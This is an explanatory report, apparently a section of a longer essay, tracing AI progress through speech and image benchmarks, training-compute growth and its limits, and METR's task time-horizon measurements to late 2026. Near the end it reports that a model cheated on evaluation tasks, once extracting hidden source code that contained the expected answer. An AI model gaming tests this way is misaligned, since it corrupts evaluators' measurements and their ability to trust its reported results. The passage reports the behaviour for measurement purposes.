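From 2017 to 2021 the record error rate on Switchboard fell by only 0.8 points, to 4.3%. Tüske and colleagues wrote that they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark. Since 4.3% is lower than either team's measurement of human error, this limit has less to do with the difficulty of the speech than with mistakes in the reference transcripts and scoring rules.

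Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, measured the effect of those mistakes. They hired a linguist to listen carefully and correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections involved contractions such as "I'm", which a script had always expanded into two words. They then rescored the output of the system that had set the 4.3% record. With newer official rules for spelling variants, its error rate was 4.39%. With the corrected transcripts it was 2.72%, or 38% lower. Further changes, such as not penalising the treatment of "uh" and "uh-huh", lowered it to 2.3%.

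Faults like these matter more as systems improve. If they added two points to every system's score, the fall from 5.1% to 4.3% was really a fall from 3.1% to 2.3%, which is 7% a year instead of 4%. This correction is rough, because the faults may not have affected every system equally, but it suggests that the real slowdown was smaller than the measured one. There was still a slowdown, because 7% a year is only half the rate of 2010 to 2017.

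The error rate kept falling faster on CallHome, which had more room for improvement. It went from 11.1% for Microsoft's system in 2016 to 6.8% for the system from Tüske and colleagues in 2021, which equaled IBM's best human transcriber. That is a fall of 9% a year, compared with 6% a year on Switchboard over the same period. Systems also came to need less training data, an improvement that record error rates don't measure. Tüske and colleagues trained another system on only 300 hours of speech and reached 5.0% on Switchboard, slightly better than Microsoft's 2017 result with 2,000 hours.

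Researchers may also have learned the peculiarities of one test after years of work on it. To guard against this, Saon and colleagues ran their 2017 system on tests from 2002 to 2004 that had gone unused for more than a decade, and found improvements there too. Seide and colleagues had used calls from one of these tests. Error on those calls fell from 18.5% with Seide and colleagues' first deep network to 5.9% in 2021.

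The flat line on Switchboard was therefore mostly a poor guide to how the technology had changed. Speech recognition had also become cheap. In 2010 the journalist Matt Thompson forecast that automatic transcription would soon be "fast, free, and decent", as quoted in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* Faria and colleagues tested commercial services in early 2022. Under their corrected scoring, Microsoft's service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about 3 cents a minute. Two human services had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3% and cost $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, respectively.

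### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. In a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, programs had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none matched the label. The table gives the winning results, as the organisers and winners published them.

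| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
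| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, was a deep network that learned its own visual features from the training photographs. Earlier winners had relied mainly on features that people designed. A version of AlexNet trained with extra photographs had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012. The runner-up's was 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so all of that year's improvement came from the new method.

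Other researchers switched to neural networks almost at once. Hinton told VentureBeat that in 2007 a conference would not accept two papers on deep learning, and that by 2013 nearly all computer vision research used neural networks. He also gave much of the credit to better computer hardware. In the same article, Emily Bender, a linguist who regularly criticises claims about deep learning, granted that there seemed to have been qualitative breakthroughs in image classification in 2012, but dismissed grander claims as hype.

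Measured in percentage points, progress slowed almost immediately after AlexNet. The error rate fell by 9.4 points in 2012, 3.1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2016. As a share of the remaining error, the yearly reduction stayed between 29% and 47% from 2012 to 2015, peaking in 2015, and then averaged 21% over the next two years. Progress after 2015 was about six and a half times slower in points than in the previous three years, but only about twice as slow proportionally.

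These figures also help distinguish a change in the rate of progress from a one-time jump. If AlexNet had been a one-time jump and the error rate had then gone back to falling by 9% a year, the winning error in 2017 would have been about 10.5%, but it was 2.25%. The new method allowed further improvements as researchers built deeper networks and found ways to train them.

From 2012 to 2015 the ImageNet error fell by 40% a year, not much faster than the 35% a year on the naval speech task of the late 1980s. Error on a new benchmark that suits current methods can fall very quickly in the first years, so a rapid fall does not by itself show that a whole field has accelerated.

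### Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applied the method the group used for chess to the contest. The error had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. At that rate, AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is about three years. Measured on the logarithm of the error, the discontinuity is four years, and on the reciprocal it is six. AI Impacts prefers these last two scales because reducing the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. None of the three results reaches the group's ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

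However, no result could have reached it on the plain error scale. A program that labelled every photograph correctly would have improved on the 2011 winner by 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of earlier progress, which gives a discontinuity of 9.75 years.

AI Impacts also had only two earlier contests, and so one interval, from which to estimate the previous rate of improvement. It acknowledges that the shape of the earlier trend is entirely ambiguous. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.5% instead of 25.8%, the earlier rate of improvement would have been 0.7 points a year and AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity of 15 years. The study shows that AlexNet was not an extreme jump relative to the year before it, but it provides very little evidence about whether image recognition improved faster after 2012 than in the previous decade.

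### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

A longer series of results exists for a related task, object detection, from PASCAL VOC. This was a yearly contest that began in 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. In the detection task, a program has to find every object of certain kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each one. Its score, mean average precision, is high when it finds most of the objects with few false alarms, and 100% is perfect.

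Progress in object detection had stalled before neural networks were used for it. In their 2013 paper on R-CNN, Ross Girshick and colleagues wrote that performance had plateaued and that progress from 2010 to 2012 had been slow, with small gains from combining existing systems. R-CNN was the first deep network to do very well on this task. It scored 53.3% on the 2012 version of the test, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best. In 2015, a detector that used ResNet scored 83.8%.

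Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* describes graphs of the same change, in which detection accuracy starts to climb in 2012 or 2013 after stagnating for years. R-CNN owed much of its success to training on ImageNet before it learned to detect objects, so the breaks on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC reflect the same advance. Unlike ImageNet, PASCAL VOC also shows several years in which researchers using the old methods made little progress.

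### What limited the later image scores

The 2015 ImageNet winner had a lower error rate than the better of the two people who tried the test for the organisers. That person got 5.1% of the labels wrong, but had to learn 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, so the score reflects memory as well as eyesight.

As with Switchboard, part of the remaining error came from mistakes in the answer key. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a public set of test photographs, were wrong. Even a program that recognised every photograph perfectly would therefore not score 100%. The winner's error could still be as low as 2.25% because a program gets five guesses per photograph, and one of them may match a wrong label.

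For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation photographs and rescored recent programs. Gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old, so some of the late progress may have come from learning the quirks of the original labelling. Faulty labels can therefore exaggerate progress as well as hide it, and it is unclear how much of the slowdown after 2015 they caused. The contest also ended in 2017, only two years after the slowdown began. These tests show little sign of continuing acceleration in either field, since even the proportional gains shrank after 2015 for images and after 2017 for speech. The scores do not establish whether the technology itself slowed as much.

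### Speech and image understanding since 2024

Speech recognition is now nearly solved for clear speech, but not for difficult recordings. The chip company NVIDIA reported that Canary-Qwen, a speech model released in July 2025, had an error rate of 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and 10.2% on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone.

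Image systems have moved from choosing labels to answering open questions about pictures, and a low ImageNet error does not guarantee reliable answers. In *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024), four leading models of the time averaged 58% accuracy on very simple visual tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross.

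## Training compute: growth since 1950 and how long it can last

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew by about half each year from the 1950s to 2010 and has grown four- or fivefold each year since. Growth sped up at about the same time that deep networks, which needed far more compute to train than earlier methods, changed speech and image recognition. Most of the extra growth came from higher spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate for many more years.

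### Estimating the compute of past systems

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. Most also had to meet a test of importance, such as 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new to have gathered many citations, so the researchers used their judgement to choose among them.

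Many papers do not report their training compute, but researchers can estimate it in two ways. The first is to count operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The second way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice.

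When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to the same paper, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. They therefore recalculated their trends on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. Errors of this size matter little in a series that spans 18 orders of magnitude. However, the estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

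### The break around 2010

| Period | Systems | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 notable systems | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| 2010–2022 | 98 notable systems | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| 2010–May 2024 | Notable systems, larger sample | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| 2018–May 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| 2020–2026 | Largest language models | 5× | 5.2 months |

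The first two rows come from Sevilla and colleagues. Their 95% intervals for the doubling time are 16 to 31 months before 2010 and 5.0 to 6.2 months after. The change is far too large to be noise, even though the earlier estimate rests on only 19 systems in 58 years.

The date of the change is much less certain. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, almost the same. The growth rate changed without a sudden jump in compute at either date, so the data alone do not show when the change happened. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 on historical grounds. Researchers were already training large models on graphics chips by then, and deep networks had done well on several tasks before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

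They also suggest that a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and that the training compute of these models doubled about every 10 months. They picked out the models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected them, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

Estimates from shorter records had varied widely. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, which found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems, and a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Extending the 3.4-month trend from 2018 to 2022 would imply about 18,000-fold growth in compute, compared with about 340-fold at the 5.7-month rate.

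### Steady growth since 2010

The next two rows of the table come from an update in which Epoch AI tripled the number of estimates. Epoch AI tested whether growth had sped up again by fitting curves with a change of slope, a sudden jump or hyperbolic growth to the data on notable systems. None fit reliably better than a simple exponential, although the data could not rule out an acceleration. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed around 2018. One possible reason is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

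Epoch AI also checked how well the trend would have predicted later models. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 4 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2023, close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month. But a forecaster in 2020 would not have known to use a fourfold rate. Data up to then showed annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable systems and 6.9-fold for the largest, which would have given forecasts of about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, respectively.

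The last row is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Its estimate of fivefold growth a year has a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, which includes the earlier figure of 4.2-fold. Growth in training compute therefore clearly sped up around 2010, but the data show no clear second acceleration to match the faster progress in AI ability after 2024.

Growth in the largest training runs may even have paused in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company focused on further training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies lacked the computing resources to enlarge the first stage of training while also running experiments and serving users. A total for training compute does not show such changes in how companies divide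 their resources.

### Cheaper chips, more chips, longer runs and higher spending

A training run can use more compute by using faster chips, using more chips or running longer. Epoch AI estimates how fast each of these has grown for the largest models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | 80% interval | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
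| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. Together they give 3.6-fold growth a year, slightly below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the three factors.

Faster chips also cost more, so this division does not separate cheaper computing from higher spending. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's recent GB300 chip is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. Across all AI chips sold, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

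Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 (5/3.5) comes from cheaper computing. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for 22%.

Higher spending accounts for an even larger part of the speedup in training compute growth around 2010. Before then, compute grew about 1.5-fold a year, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers with a constant budget could have achieved most of that growth just by replacing their computers. Computing has since become cheaper at about the same rate as before, or slightly more slowly, so falling prices cannot explain why compute began to grow four- or fivefold a year. The switch from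 ordinary processors to graphics chips probably gave a large gain around 2010, but a one-time gain cannot sustain faster growth for 16 years. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

### When a training run would cost 1% of US output

The latest estimates put the cost of the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for the models it released, out of about $5 billion on all research computing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart with data to July 2026, still puts the record in that range.

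A rough calculation for a more recent model is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by the hourly rent. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's list of key findings, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs $700 million.

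Suppose, then, that the most expensive run costs $500 million, that this grows 3.5-fold a year, and that US output stays at $30 trillion. One per cent of output is $300 billion, or 600 times the starting cost. The time needed is

ln 600 / ln 3.5 = 6.40/1.25 = 5.1 years.

The date is the second half of 2029 if we count from mid-2024, and the second half of 2031 if we count from July 2026. Starting at $700 million makes it about three months earlier, and letting US output grow by 5% a year makes it about two months later.

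The growth rate matters much more. The record in Poleg's chart has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or about twofold a year. At that rate, a training run would not cost 1% of US output until late 2035. The chart may miss the most expensive recent runs, because companies now reveal less about their models.

The cost could rise above 1% of US output, but if it kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would equal all of US output 3.7 years after reaching 1%. The present growth rate therefore cannot last far into the 2030s.

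A company's total spending on computing is much higher than the cost of one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, its yearly bill, including the cost of serving customers, would reach $300 billion in early 2028.

### Limits on money, electricity and chips

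Training compute has grown much faster than the resources it depends on, which is possible only while it takes a growing share of them.

Money is the most immediate limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is already over 2% of US output, and the projected increase for 2027 is only about 30%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by mid-2026 these investments were on course to exceed the companies' cash from operations. Further growth will therefore depend more on borrowing and outside investors. Investors can supply far more money if they expect a profit, but Epoch AI argues that when the next expansion costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, they will want to see results from one expansion before funding another.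 Larger projects also take longer to build, which slows growth further.

Electricity and construction limit the size of a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Builders have kept up with those trends so far. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But that is 3.3-fold growth a year, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Companies have to make up the difference by training for longer or by spreading a run over several sites.

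The length of training runs is also limited. A company that starts a run today commits itself to today's methods, while a rival that starts a few months later can use better ones and finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months not worthwhile, and that the largest models will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length has been growing 1.4-fold a year. If it stops growing, growth in training compute will slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster.

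The supply of chips is growing even more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year, so spending has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory, also limited production in 2025.

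The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The world's total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued and the three companies started with a 25% share and grew fivefold a year, they would be using all of it after about two years. The practical limit would come sooner because other companies want chips too. After that, Epoch AI notes, their growth would depend on total production, and speeding that up would require dramatic economic changes.

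Based on these estimates, a slowdown is likely around 2027 or 2028, but the exact date is uncertain. Epoch AI's own publications differ, and *Trends in AI* says the growth in training compute, costs and data centres appears set to continue through 2030. Growth could also slow without returning to its old pace. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales are growing now, it would double every nine months, compared with every 21 months before 2010.

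### Better algorithms and automated research

Progress could continue at the present rate if better methods made up for slower growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop a model of a given ability about threefold each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this gives 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, methods would have to improve sixfold a year to maintain that growth. If methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, about three quarters as fast on a logarithmic scale.

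A faster rate is conceivable. According to one study in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the change of method that produced reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks as much as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But some of that improvement came from using more compute for reinforcement learning. In early 2025, companies said they could keep increasing that compute at their current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

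AI systems could also do more of the research themselves, and some evidence suggests they already help. Contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed code that would normally take very high effort on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. If this help grows quickly enough, progress in methods could speed up even as growth in compute slows.

Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 Epoch AI report that the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. They would also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments are the scarce resource, slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement of methods. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that existing data are too weak to show how far extra research effort can replace experiments, and that researchers should test this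 directly.

### How much a slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if experiments are the scarce resource. Becker works at METR, which calls its measure of task length the time horizon. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the methods and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The product *AC* is effective compute. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

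If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon then grows at γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of compute, where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies γ was also constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

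They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute. With γ at about 0.45, ten times as much compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive. For most of the models, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

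The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four. Delays also grow if returns to compute are falling, as the flattening for the largest models suggests. In a version that allows for this, the milestone of 50% success on week-long tasks slips by seven years instead of two.

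Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. A much bigger assumption is that automated research cannot speed up progress without more compute, and the forecast does not apply if it can.

The model also fits recent data less well than it fit the data to 2025. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, while training compute has shown no clear acceleration. METR has found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will reach month-long tasks before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins, and the four-year delay will not occur. Slower growth in compute could still delay progress to longer tasks.

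## The length of tasks AI can finish, 2019 to 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's graph of time horizons the most famous chart in AI. The graph is some of the strongest evidence for a recent acceleration, but its latest points are very uncertain because most of METR's tasks are now too easy for the models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. It takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

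To find these lengths, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times only, and nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. The attempts added up to 2,529 hours, but the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that gave it tools. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark at about the level people reached.

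Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs and σ is the same logistic function as in test theory. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is ½, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to *h* = 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks.

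Finally, the researchers plotted the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

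### From seven months to about four

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend, and that progress might have sped up in 2024.

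In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. A horizon that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) each year, which gives the growth rates in the table.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth a year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year |
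|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses the old estimates for them in both columns.

Switching to the new tasks accounts for some of the faster growth measured on them. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time since 2024 was slightly more than half the long-run figure.

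Leaving the fast years out of the baseline hardly changes the long-run doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 8.5 minutes on the old tasks. That is eight doublings in 57 months, or about one every seven months. From then to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every five months on the old tasks and every four on the new ones.

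The 89-day doubling time is shorter still, partly because the trend starts in 2024, at the end of a lull. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the old tasks, hardly longer than the GPT-4 version from six months before. The 89-day figure also depends on very few models. A doubling time of around four months is a safer summary of the recent pace, and it still means eightfold growth a year instead of threefold. The speed-up came at about the same time as the first reasoning models.

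### The measurements of 2026

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates in METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
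| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 was slightly wider when METR corrected its estimate in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap of between three and four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

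These intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. To estimate the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and for the strongest models it has almost no longer ones. METR calculates each interval by repeating the fit on random resamples of the tasks, so the result depends heavily on which of the few long tasks each resample includes. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

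Cheating made it hard to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they are discarded, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating attempts count as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

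In November 2026, METR released a new version of the measure, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year.

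This latest result fits the faster trend better than the old one. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours gives 39 hours after a year, about a working week. The agreement is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

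### How modelling choices change the estimates

As models reach the end of METR's range, their horizon estimates depend more on the details of the fit. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

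The shape of the curve affects the estimates even without this mistake. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

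Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Of the methods METR compared, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and excluding them cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. Most of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from a handful of machine learning problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

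METR's figures for task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. It has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

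Most of these changes affect the newest models more than older ones, so they would make recent progress look slower, but the effect on the trend is modest. One of METR's corrections reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, which is about two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the recent pace. Over two years, the horizon grows about 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days and 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days. Measurement error could explain the whole difference only if METR had overestimated the latest horizons about 23-fold relative to those of two years earlier.

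The exact size of the speed-up is still uncertain because most of the long tasks have no human times, so their lengths are estimated. A consistent error in those estimates would distort the measured acceleration in 2025. METR reported this point, raised by its researcher Tom Cunningham, in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations.

### Horizons at 80% success

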